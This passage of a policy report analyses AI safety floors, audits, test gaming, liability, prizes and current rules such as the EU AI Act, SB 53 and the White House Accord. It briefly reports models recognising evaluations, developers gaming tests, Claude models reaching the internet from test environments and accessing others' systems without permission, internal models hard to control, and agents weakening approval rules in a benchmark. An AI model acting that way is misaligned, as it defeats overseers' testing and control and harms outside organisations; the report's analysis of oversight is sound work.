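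| Compliance review | Whether the firm follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework is good enough |
| Audit with deep access | Whether the firm's safety claims are true, including claims about unpublished tests | Later changes, and deception hidden from the auditor |

The third and fourth rows reflect a distinction that *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws between compliance reviews and adequacy reviews. An adequacy review asks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to control the risks. A company with a weak framework could still pass a compliance review by following it.

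Compliance reviews also vary greatly in depth. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads documents on how the company intends to govern itself, and the company announces only that a review took place. A regulator would learn very little about β from this. The most comprehensive version adds technical experts, staff interviews and access to monitoring systems and code, and the company delays some actions until it complies in key areas.

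Reviews may still improve conduct. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. They also warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. Some of the cost of a review doesn't depend on its size, so it burdens small developers most, like the fixed compliance cost in the earlier single-developer model.

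An audit reveals more if the auditor can see how the company ran its tests and which results it left out. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access to private information and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 was feasible in January 2026. No AI audit at that time could therefore have reliably ruled out a deliberate fraud like Volkswagen's.

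Audits also go out of date quickly. Developers change their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose continuous automated checks, new reviews after major changes, and conclusions that expire when their assumptions no longer hold. An auditor that depends on the developer for its income also has a reason to be lenient.

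Access to records of real use is more valuable to an auditor than repeating the developer's test, because the model can recognise the test whoever runs it. With those records, the auditor could make the kind of comparison that Hsu and Arnesen made, and check whether the gap between test and use is stable enough to correct for.

### Why an imperfect test can still make models safer

A developer that has to raise its score will usually do so partly by making its model safer. For example, suppose the single developer with c = 0, which prefers a safety level of 0.5, needs a score of 0.6. Raising true safety by s above 0.5 reduces its profit by s². Suppose it can also game the test, raising the score by g without improving safety, at a cost of kg². The cheapest combination then gets a share k/(1 + k) of the increase from real safety improvements and the rest from gaming.

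True safety rises to 0.55 if gaming is as expensive as safety work (k = 1), to 0.58 if it is four times as expensive, and to 0.52 if it is a quarter as expensive. Safety always rises a little here because the first small improvement costs the developer almost nothing. It might not rise for a developer that would do no safety work without the rule, because that developer might meet a low floor by gaming alone.

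Volkswagen's software is close to the case where k is zero, because once engineers had written it, installing it in another car was nearly free. It became expensive when the company was caught, which eventually cost more than €30 billion. Secret questions, unannounced tests and audits raise k in the same way, so they can make a test more effective even when they verify little by themselves.

There is some evidence that improving a model on an imperfect test also makes it safer in real use. After incidents with a new model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures it had seen. It found that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour once it was back in use. But OpenAI wanted to fix a model that its own staff were using, so it had less reason to game the tests than a developer that only needs to pass them.

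Passing a test may also reduce overall safety if courts, customers or the developer's own managers treat it as proof that the model is safe and drop other precautions that did more for safety than the test. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and describe using several independent layers of protection so that one can work when another fails.

Layered safety checks have to fail for different reasons to add much protection. If each of three checks misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if the checks miss it because the model detects that it is being tested, three similar tests may do little better than one. Monitoring the model in real use would then add more protection than a fourth test of the same kind.

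## What AI firms have done under existing standards

The Chinese standard sets a pass mark for safety, a 95% refusal rate, but none of the main American and European rules for general-purpose AI does. These rules mostly require developers to assess risks, write down how they will control them and report what goes wrong. A company can therefore comply with all of the rules without anyone knowing its model's β.

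### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Whom it binds | Type of standard | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | Process | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Process, plus an outcome that the company defines | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply |
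| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Process | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Process | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | Process | None |

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

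The European Commission can now evaluate a model before release, restrict its sale and fine its provider, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, and a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

So far the Commission has mostly asked firms for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The office also opened a channel for downstream firms to report problems with the models they build on. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

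The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises its safety chapter. A company defines tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and gives independent evaluators access. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not put the model on the market until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. This last requirement acts as a minimum safety standard, but the company chooses its level, θ.

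Other parts of the Code are less closely related to β. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a commitment to divide responsibility for risk among a company's staff, give them enough money and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. It includes a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer that earns more than $500 million a year and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the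 $500 million threshold. For most of these companies, a public court case would probably do more damage than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also enacted a similar law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) found no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August 2026.

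The White House Accord on Super Intelligence partly fills that gap with promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the model, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

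The companies agreed on dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum internal standards are the closest the Accord comes to a safety floor, but they apply to a company's controls rather than to the safety of its models. Gan expects the Accord not to slow the companies' race because it leaves them free to choose their speed.

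Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. None had become law by 4 December.

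### Floors that companies write for themselves

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls developers' voluntary commitments the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems. Even the Code and SB 53 largely hold a company to its own framework.

A company has little reason to write a floor above the safety level it already prefers. In the single-developer model with c = 0, a developer that earns 1 per unit of safety chooses a safety level of 0.5, so promising to stay at 0.5 does not reduce its profit at first. The promise matters if circumstances change, for example if a new rival lowers the developer's return on safety to 0.8. The developer would then prefer a level of 0.4, and keeping its promise would reduce its profit by 0.01. The effect of such a floor therefore depends on how easily the company can rewrite it.

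SB 53 makes it a little harder for companies to rewrite their frameworks. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that, under the Code, the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and any updates within five business days of their confirmation. Both rules expose a company to criticism if it weakens its framework, but neither sets a limit in advance on how far it may do so.

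Some frameworks also allow a company to relax its safeguards if its rivals are less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and it promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

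Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which it would also press the US government for regulation. In February 2026 the company went further and, according to Time, dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

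Whether such a clause is reasonable depends on the type of harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon will choose whichever capable model is easiest to misuse. Once a rival offers an unguarded model, a careful company's safeguards prevent much less harm but still inconvenience its honest customers. This argument doesn't apply to accidents, because a coding agent that deletes its user's files does the same damage whatever rivals sell. Making that agent safer prevents as much harm as before.

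One developer's use of these clauses can also trigger another's. Suppose three developers each hold themselves to a safety level of 0.5, but each may drop to just above the level of its least careful rival. A newcomer selling a model with a safety level of 0.2 could bring all three down to little more than 0.2. A legal floor of 0.4 that also applied to the newcomer would keep all four at 0.4 or above. Before the newcomer arrived, that floor would have seemed pointless because all three developers already exceeded it.

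### Who signed the Code, and how much signing reveals

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In its July 2025 announcement, it objected to the copyright rules and other parts that it considered harmful to innovation. Its partial refusal is therefore poor evidence that companies resist safety requirements in particular.

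Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't adhere to the Code must still demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways.

Which documents a company signs is weak evidence of how safe its models are. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord but aren't on the Code's list of signatories, while Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the Accord. Companies that signed the same document can also sell very different models.

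*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences in AI agents that edit files in a simulated office. Each test starts with harmless requests and later introduces a risky one, such as weakening an approval rule. The agent fails only if it changes a file into a state the researchers defined beforehand as unsafe. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed 92.9% of the time, although both companies had signed the Code. The average failure rate for nine models was 44.4%.

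The nine models together refused only five of 1,020 harmless requests in high-risk settings, so refusing everything doesn't explain the better results. In scenarios based on the Code's category of loss of control, the average failure rate was 93.3%, and every model failed at least 70% of the time. These results don't show that any company broke the Code, because the Code lets companies define acceptable risk. Both named models are also small and inexpensive. The software around the model affects the results too. In one setup, GPT-5.3 failed only 3.8% of the time, but it also did less of the legitimate work.

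### What companies did with their 2023 promises

Researchers have measured compliance most systematically for eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find flaws, protect model weights from theft and help people identify AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024.

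*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. It used only information that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and excluded press reports and leaks. A company received a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

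OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, or four indicators. The average was 53%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories hardly develop models, so protecting model weights was less relevant to them. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

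A high score doesn't show that a company did more than it promised, either. A company would receive the same point for external testing whether it let one outside expert attack its model or fifty. Three of the indicators concern research on society's greatest challenges and public education about AI, which may be worthwhile but add little to β. There are also no scores from before the commitments for comparison. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed as a result.

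The six highest-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. The Forum may spread good practice among its members, as the nuclear industry's joint body did after Three Mile Island. But the six are also among the largest and most closely watched companies on the list, so they might have scored well without the Forum.

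### Models that companies held back

The most striking examples of restraint in autumn 2026 were unreleased models. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

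OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

As Anthropic's point shows, a company can comply with any minimum standard that applies only to release by keeping an unsafe model for its own staff, but the model may still cause harm outside the company. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. SB 53 covers internal use but sets no level of safety that an internal model must reach. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally, to follow those frameworks, and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments.

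Such a floor may also reduce performance a lot for customers but only a little for the developer. Customers get the weaker public model, while the developer can still use the stronger one to write code and do research, and may even gain on rivals that have no such model.

No federal statute required American developers to withhold these models, but withholding one may still be the most profitable choice. A model that its developer can't control is a poor product for many customers, and releasing it would invite lawsuits and stricter regulation.

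METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has given a rare outside view of how Anthropic follows its own policy. In November 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

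METR published that estimate on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing is consistent with outside scrutiny having influenced the announcement, but Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

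None of the rules described above specifically requires a developer to let outsiders estimate how fast its research is accelerating. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than it had to by giving METR access. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Other researchers can't check METR's conclusion without that evidence.

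### What over-compliance looks like where regulators measure it

Over-compliance is much easier to study in the American paper industry than in AI. Permits limit the organic waste and suspended solids that mills may discharge into rivers, and mills regularly report their discharges. Researchers can measure over-compliance by subtracting the reported discharge from the limit.

In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward compared mills' discharges with how strictly regulators had recently enforced the rules. Mills commonly discharged only about half of what their permits allowed. When the threat of enforcement increased, many mills already well below their limits cut their discharges further, and mills that had exceeded their limits often cut theirs by more than the law required.

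A fine can also deter violations at other mills. In an earlier study of the industry, published in 2005, Shimshack and Ward estimated that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from mills learning that the regulator was serious about enforcement.

Stricter enforcement affects even mills that are far below their discharge limits, although in the simplest single-developer model, a standard that the developer already exceeds changes nothing. Shimshack and Ward's first explanation is that mills can't fully control their discharges. Suppose a mill has a limit of 100 units a month, and its discharges vary around its target with a standard deviation of 20. It saves 1 for each unit it doesn't remove, and each violation costs it 370. Its most profitable target is then about 60, and it exceeds the limit in 2.3%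 of months. If stricter enforcement doubles the cost of a violation, the most profitable target falls to about 54, and violations fall to 1% of months.

Their other explanation is that the same equipment often removes several pollutants. A mill that builds a treatment plant large enough to meet a strict limit on organic waste may end up far below its limit on solids.

Both explanations could apply to AI. A developer that can't fully predict how its model will behave has a reason to leave a safety margin, and a larger penalty should widen that margin. Safety training for one kind of dangerous request may also reduce others. But the paper mills faced numerical limits, regular measurement and regulators who had fined neighbouring mills. AI developers in Europe and America face no numerical limits, and the EU's enforcement powers were only four months old in December 2026. The mills therefore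 show how firms may respond to credible enforcement of an outcome standard, which most AI developers have not experienced.

### What conduct reveals about motive

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. Each may have wanted to warn others, avoid the greater embarrassment of a leak, or stay on good terms with regulators who could demand the information anyway. The disclosures alone are not enough to determine the companies' motives.

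Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three weeks before President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The companies' commitments remained in place. Researchers could score the same 30 indicators again to see which practices companies dropped after the administration behind those commitments left office. Lower scores would suggest that political pressure had mattered, but stable scores would be harder to interpret because customers, state laws or habit could also keep a practice going.

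The same method could test the effect of the EU's powers. Researchers could check whether safeguards improved more around August 2026 at companies that sell advanced models in the EU than at companies that don't. Comparing companies that signed the Code with those that didn't would be less informative, because careful companies may be more willing to sign.

If a company turns on a safeguard in the EU and leaves it off elsewhere, the law is the likely reason. It is harder to tell whether the law is the reason when a company uses the safeguard everywhere, because the company may care about safety or may want to avoid the expense of maintaining two versions.

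Choices that cost a company money are the best evidence of whether it cares about more than profit. Signing the Accord costs very little, so even a company that cared only about profit might sign. Holding back a profitable model while a rival sells a comparable one would be much harder to explain by profit alone. The clauses that let companies relax their safeguards cover much the same situation, and the companies that wrote them were unwilling to promise to hold back their models.

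## How high to set the floor and what to add to it

A regulator that sets θ itself needs a reason to overrule the developer's choice of safety. Economists usually give two reasons: a product may harm people who neither make nor buy it, and buyers may be unable to judge how safe it is. Where neither is true, a floor mainly takes away products that informed buyers preferred.

### Buyers who cannot judge safety

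Suppose sellers offer two medical chatbots in equal numbers. The careful one is worth $10 a month to a buyer and costs $7.50 to supply, while the careless one is worth $4 and costs $3. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7, the average value, so the careful sellers lose money and leave. Buyers then expect a careless chatbot and pay $4, and each sale creates only $1 of net value. A floor that bars the careless chatbot brings the careful one back, and each sale creates $2.50. But if the careless chatbot cost only $1 to supply, the floor would reduce the net value of each sale from $3 to $2.50.

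Leland (1979) showed that quality tends to fall in this way whenever buyers know less than sellers, and that a floor raises welfare in some of these markets but is generally not the ideal solution. Metzger re-examined the argument in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and concluded that buyers' ignorance alone doesn't justify a floor. A trustworthy safety label would also let buyers tell the two chatbots apart while leaving the cheap one on sale, but it wouldn't help outsiders.

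Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. AI companies' own safety frameworks don't seem too strict, probably because each binds only the company that wrote it, whereas a profession's standard keeps out competitors and so raises its members' fees. Leland's warning would become relevant if the leading developers wrote a standard that every entrant had to meet.

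### The best level when outsiders are at risk

In the single-developer model with c = 0, a developer with a private return of s chooses a safety level of s/2. If each unit of safety also spares outsiders harm worth E, the total net benefit at safety level β is (s + E)β − β². This total is highest where the benefit of another unit, s + E, equals its cost, 2β, so the best level is (s + E)/2. With s = 0.4 and E = 1, the best level is 0.7, but an unregulated developer chooses 0.2. Compared with no floor, a floor of 0.7 spares outsiders harm worth 0.5 and lowers the developer's payoff by 0.25.

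This developer can only just afford that floor. Its profit, including what it earns from performance, falls from 0.29 to 0.04, and it would withdraw if the floor were about 0.74. If E were 1.2, the best floor would be 0.8, which the developer could not afford. The regulator would then have to accept a lower floor, subsidise the developer or lose the product. Losing the product is the right outcome if, at every level of safety the developer can afford, the remaining harm exceeds what the product is worth.

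The best level for the floor also depends on how safety work affects the cost of performance. The general formula is (s + E − c)/(2(1 − c²)). When safety work makes performance more expensive (c = 0.5), the best level is 0.6, but the developer withdraws at about 0.51. When safety work makes performance cheaper (c = −0.5), the best level is about 1.27 and the developer stays in business. A regulator therefore needs to know how safety work affects the cost of performance as well as how much harm a model could do.

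Setting the floor slightly below the best level sacrifices little of the gain, because the loss grows with the square of the distance. With c = 0, a floor of 0.45, halfway between 0.2 and the best level of 0.7, delivers three quarters of the possible gain. A floor of 0.65 delivers 99% of it, but a floor of 0.75 makes the developer exit. When the best level is this close to the exit point, an uncertain regulator should set the floor below its estimate of the best level. Regulators will usually be uncertain, because for a rare catastrophe E depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

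### Developers with different costs

If a second developer's safety work costs twice as much, 2β² instead of β², its best level is 0.35. A regulator that has to set one floor for both developers does best at about 0.47. The low-cost developer then stops well short of 0.7, while the high-cost one does more than is worthwhile and makes almost no profit. The single floor still achieves 78% of the gain that two separate floors would bring.

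Setting a separate floor for each developer requires the regulator to know each one's costs, and every developer would gain by exaggerating them. If the regulator instead paid each developer 1 for every unit of safety, one would choose 0.7 and the other 0.35, and neither would have to reveal its costs.

### When liability does better than a standard

Firms also differ in how much harm they could do. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that each firm knows its own potential for harm but the regulator knows only how that potential is distributed across firms. The best single standard therefore suits a firm of average danger. It makes less dangerous firms spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability adjusts to each firm, but it is too weak when victims may not sue or when the firm can't pay.

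In Shavell's worked example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. If the regulator relies on a standard alone, it should require each firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what changes when firms are also liable.

| Firm's assets and chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
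|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000, 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000, 50% | Standard | $86.12 | All |

In the first two rows, the regulator can lower the standard because the more dangerous firms exceed it anyway for fear of lawsuits. In the last row, liability is too weak to push any firm above the standard, so adding liability achieves nothing. If firms could pay for all the harm they caused and victims always sued, liability alone would be best.

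Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something firms don't about the danger. With the liability in the first row, if accidents do $10,000 more harm than firms expect, the best standard rises from $70 to $81. If they do $10,000 less, the regulator should set no standard, because liability already makes firms too careful. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) adds administrative costs to the comparison. These costs favour liability, since courts act only after harm has happened, while a regulator has to check every firm.

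General-purpose AI falls into different rows for different harms. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's files knows a lot about the fault, can pay for the damage and is easy to identify. The damage from a catastrophe could far exceed the developer's assets, and a government may know more than the developer about how a terrorist group would use a model. This suggests a strict floor for catastrophic risks and a lighter one, backed by liability, for ordinary accidents.

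Some American proposals would increase AI developers' liability, and others would reduce it. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes shielding participating developers from tort claims when users misuse their models. In Shavell's first case, removing liability would raise the best standard from $70 to $86.12, so a legislature that grants such a shield should ask for a stricter standard in return.

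### A prize for the safer model

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding safety above the floor with a prize rather than through liability. It starts with a regulator that only passes or fails models. A developer gains nothing from spending too little to pass or more than it needs to. Every developer that takes part therefore meets the threshold exactly, and those for which release is worth less than the cost of passing stay out. This is the single-developer result with s = 0.

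In the auction, the regulator randomly pairs the models that meet the minimum safety standard and gives a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer of the safer model in each pair. The losers may still release their models, but no developer gets back what it spent on safety.

Suppose developers value the prize at anything from zero to $40 million, all values equally likely. A developer that values it at $20 million does best to spend $5 million beyond the threshold. It then wins half the time, for an expected gain of $5 million. If it spent nothing extra, it would never win, and if it spent $20 million extra, it would always win but gain nothing. A developer that values the prize at $40 million does spend $20 million beyond the threshold.

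Averaged across all developers, the extra safety spending is $6.7 million and the prizes are worth $13.3 million, so each extra dollar of safety spending requires about $2 in prizes. A prize of faster approval, however, might cost the regulator much less than it is worth to the winner.

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15%. These are the largest gains they computed from their model, not observations of real companies. The 20% refers to spending. Their formula gives a gain of about 19% when passing costs a quarter of the most any developer could earn, but only about 10% when it costs three quarters. If costs rise with the square of safety, as in the single-developer model, spending 20% more raises safety by less than 10%.

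More developers participate because of the added money, which the pass-or-fail regulator in the comparison doesn't pay. If that regulator split the same money equally among all developers that passed, it would probably attract even more of them, though none would exceed the threshold. The prize also has to be large. In the model, it averages a quarter of a developer's total potential gain. For an AI model worth $3 billion to release, the paper's example for Google, the prize would be about $1 billion, while the paper's example of a tax credit is $10,000.

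The theorem about stopping at the threshold assumes that safety brings the developer no private return. Tsoy instead assumes that accidents cost firms money, as do the other single-developer examples here. With s = 0.4, a developer exceeds a floor of 0.1 without any prize, so a regulator that offered one would partly be paying for safety it would have got anyway. The theorem's assumption fits safeguards against misuse by strangers much better, so a prize would do most good there.

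The auction also needs an accurate score, because even a small difference can decide the winner, while a pass mark only requires the regulator to judge whether a model is safe enough. If two models' true scores differ by 0.01 and each measured score has a standard error of 0.01, the less safe model wins 24% of the time. Developers would also have a reason to keep gaming the test after passing it. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of the evaluation to future work and suggest audits and the threat of legal action to keep developers honest.

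Their last assumption is that more compliance always costs more. To support it, they trained image classifiers on increasingly balanced data, and a measure of unfairness between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. But Anthropic's newest classifiers let fewer attacks through than its earlier ones and use a small fraction of the computing, so spending is a poor guide to safety when methods improve quickly.

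### Fines and subsidies

A regulator can bring the developer with s = 0.4 and E = 1 to the best level in several ways, which differ mainly in who pays.

| Tool | Safety | Developer's profit | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Charge of 1 per unit of safety below 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Subsidy of 1 per unit of safety above 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.5 |

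The floor works only if breaking it is unprofitable. The developer saves 0.25 by staying at 0.2, so if the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 0.5. The charge gives a developer more freedom, but it can still drive one out of business. The high-cost developer would choose 0.35, owe another 0.35 under the charge and make a loss, while the subsidy would keep it in business.

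Tsoy finds the same division in his supply-chain model. Fines for accidents raise safety and lower profits, which might slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies raise both but need public money. The regulator also has to subsidise the right firm. If downstream firms are topping up the developer's safety work to a fixed total, a subsidy to them makes products safer, while a subsidy to the developer mostly shifts work from them to the developer. Tsoy suggests paying for part of a developer subsidy with taxes on the firms that benefit.

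A charge based on expected harm requires the state to estimate that harm, whereas a court can wait and see how much occurs. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, therefore recommends using liability in full and a tax only for the harm that escapes lawsuits. The tax is most needed for catastrophes, but their expected harm is also the hardest to estimate. The state would probably have to help the victims of a catastrophe anyway, which makes it an unpaid insurer of the developer. Trout points out that when the US government has openly acted as an insurer, for terrorism and nuclear accidents, it has charged essentially flat rates, which give careful firms no discount.

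Thin profits are also a safety risk. Trout cites studies in which firms with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. If a floor leaves a developer with a profit of 0.04, the developer may cut spending on whatever the test doesn't cover.

Arbel favours tax credits for safety research, modelled on the American credit for drugs against rare diseases. He argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. His example of spending that needs redirecting is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of its computing power and later left it with 1% to 2%. The main objection is that safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities work. Arbel replies that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so they wouldn't design elaborate schemes to divert a modest credit. But a company could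 simply relabel work it was going to do anyway, and the government would then pay for research that the credit didn't bring about.

### When the floor follows best practice

AI methods improve quickly, so a fixed floor soon becomes too low. But raising it to whatever the best developer has achieved gives developers a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers held back because beating one year's target meant getting a higher one the next year.

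Suppose a developer can spend $100 million researching a better safeguard that would earn it an extra $40 million a year from customers until rivals matched it. If rivals take five years, the developer earns an extra $200 million and does the research. If the regulator makes the new level compulsory after two years, rivals have to catch up by then, and the developer earns only $80 million, less than the research cost. A developer that had already found the safeguard might keep it secret.

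Courts can produce the same effect. Arbel hopes that incentives will establish best practices that become the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence law. That would bring slower companies up to the standard, but a company that improved its practice would also raise the standard it could be held to in future lawsuits. Laws that hold companies to their own published frameworks have a similar weakness. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that such laws may lead companies to publish frameworks that require little of them.

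The effect can reverse if the inventor of a safeguard profits when rivals have to adopt it. Arbel proposes patents on safety methods, with compulsory licences at modest royalties. If four rivals each paid $10 million a year for the safeguard above, the developer would earn as much after the floor rose as before, and might lobby for the increase.

A regulator can also weaken the ratchet by tying the floor to the median developer, since the leader's improvements don't move the median. Another way is to announce increases years in advance, as Congress did with car emissions. This preserves the reward for innovation, but it requires predicting what will be possible, and forecasts about AI go out of date quickly.

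### Whether a weak floor is worth having first

In the single-developer model, a weak floor can still be effective, because the first increases in safety above the unregulated level bring the largest gains. But a floor below that level has no effect, and when one firm builds the AI model and another adapts it, a low floor on the finished product alone can backfire.

The political argument is that a weak rule makes a strong one easier to introduce later. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* supports weak rules mainly for this reason, although it considers them unlikely to prevent human extinction by themselves. Regulators need to know who can build advanced AI before they can restrict it. Compulsory tests and protection for whistleblowers also make it more likely that dangerous behaviour becomes public while there is still time to respond.

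But the essay points out that campaigners could spend the same time on stronger rules, and that legislators may feel they have already dealt with the problem. It found little evidence on which effect is larger. The most rigorous study it cites, from 1983, pooled research on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and sometimes people became less likely to agree. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about legislators, who have lobbyists and elections to consider.

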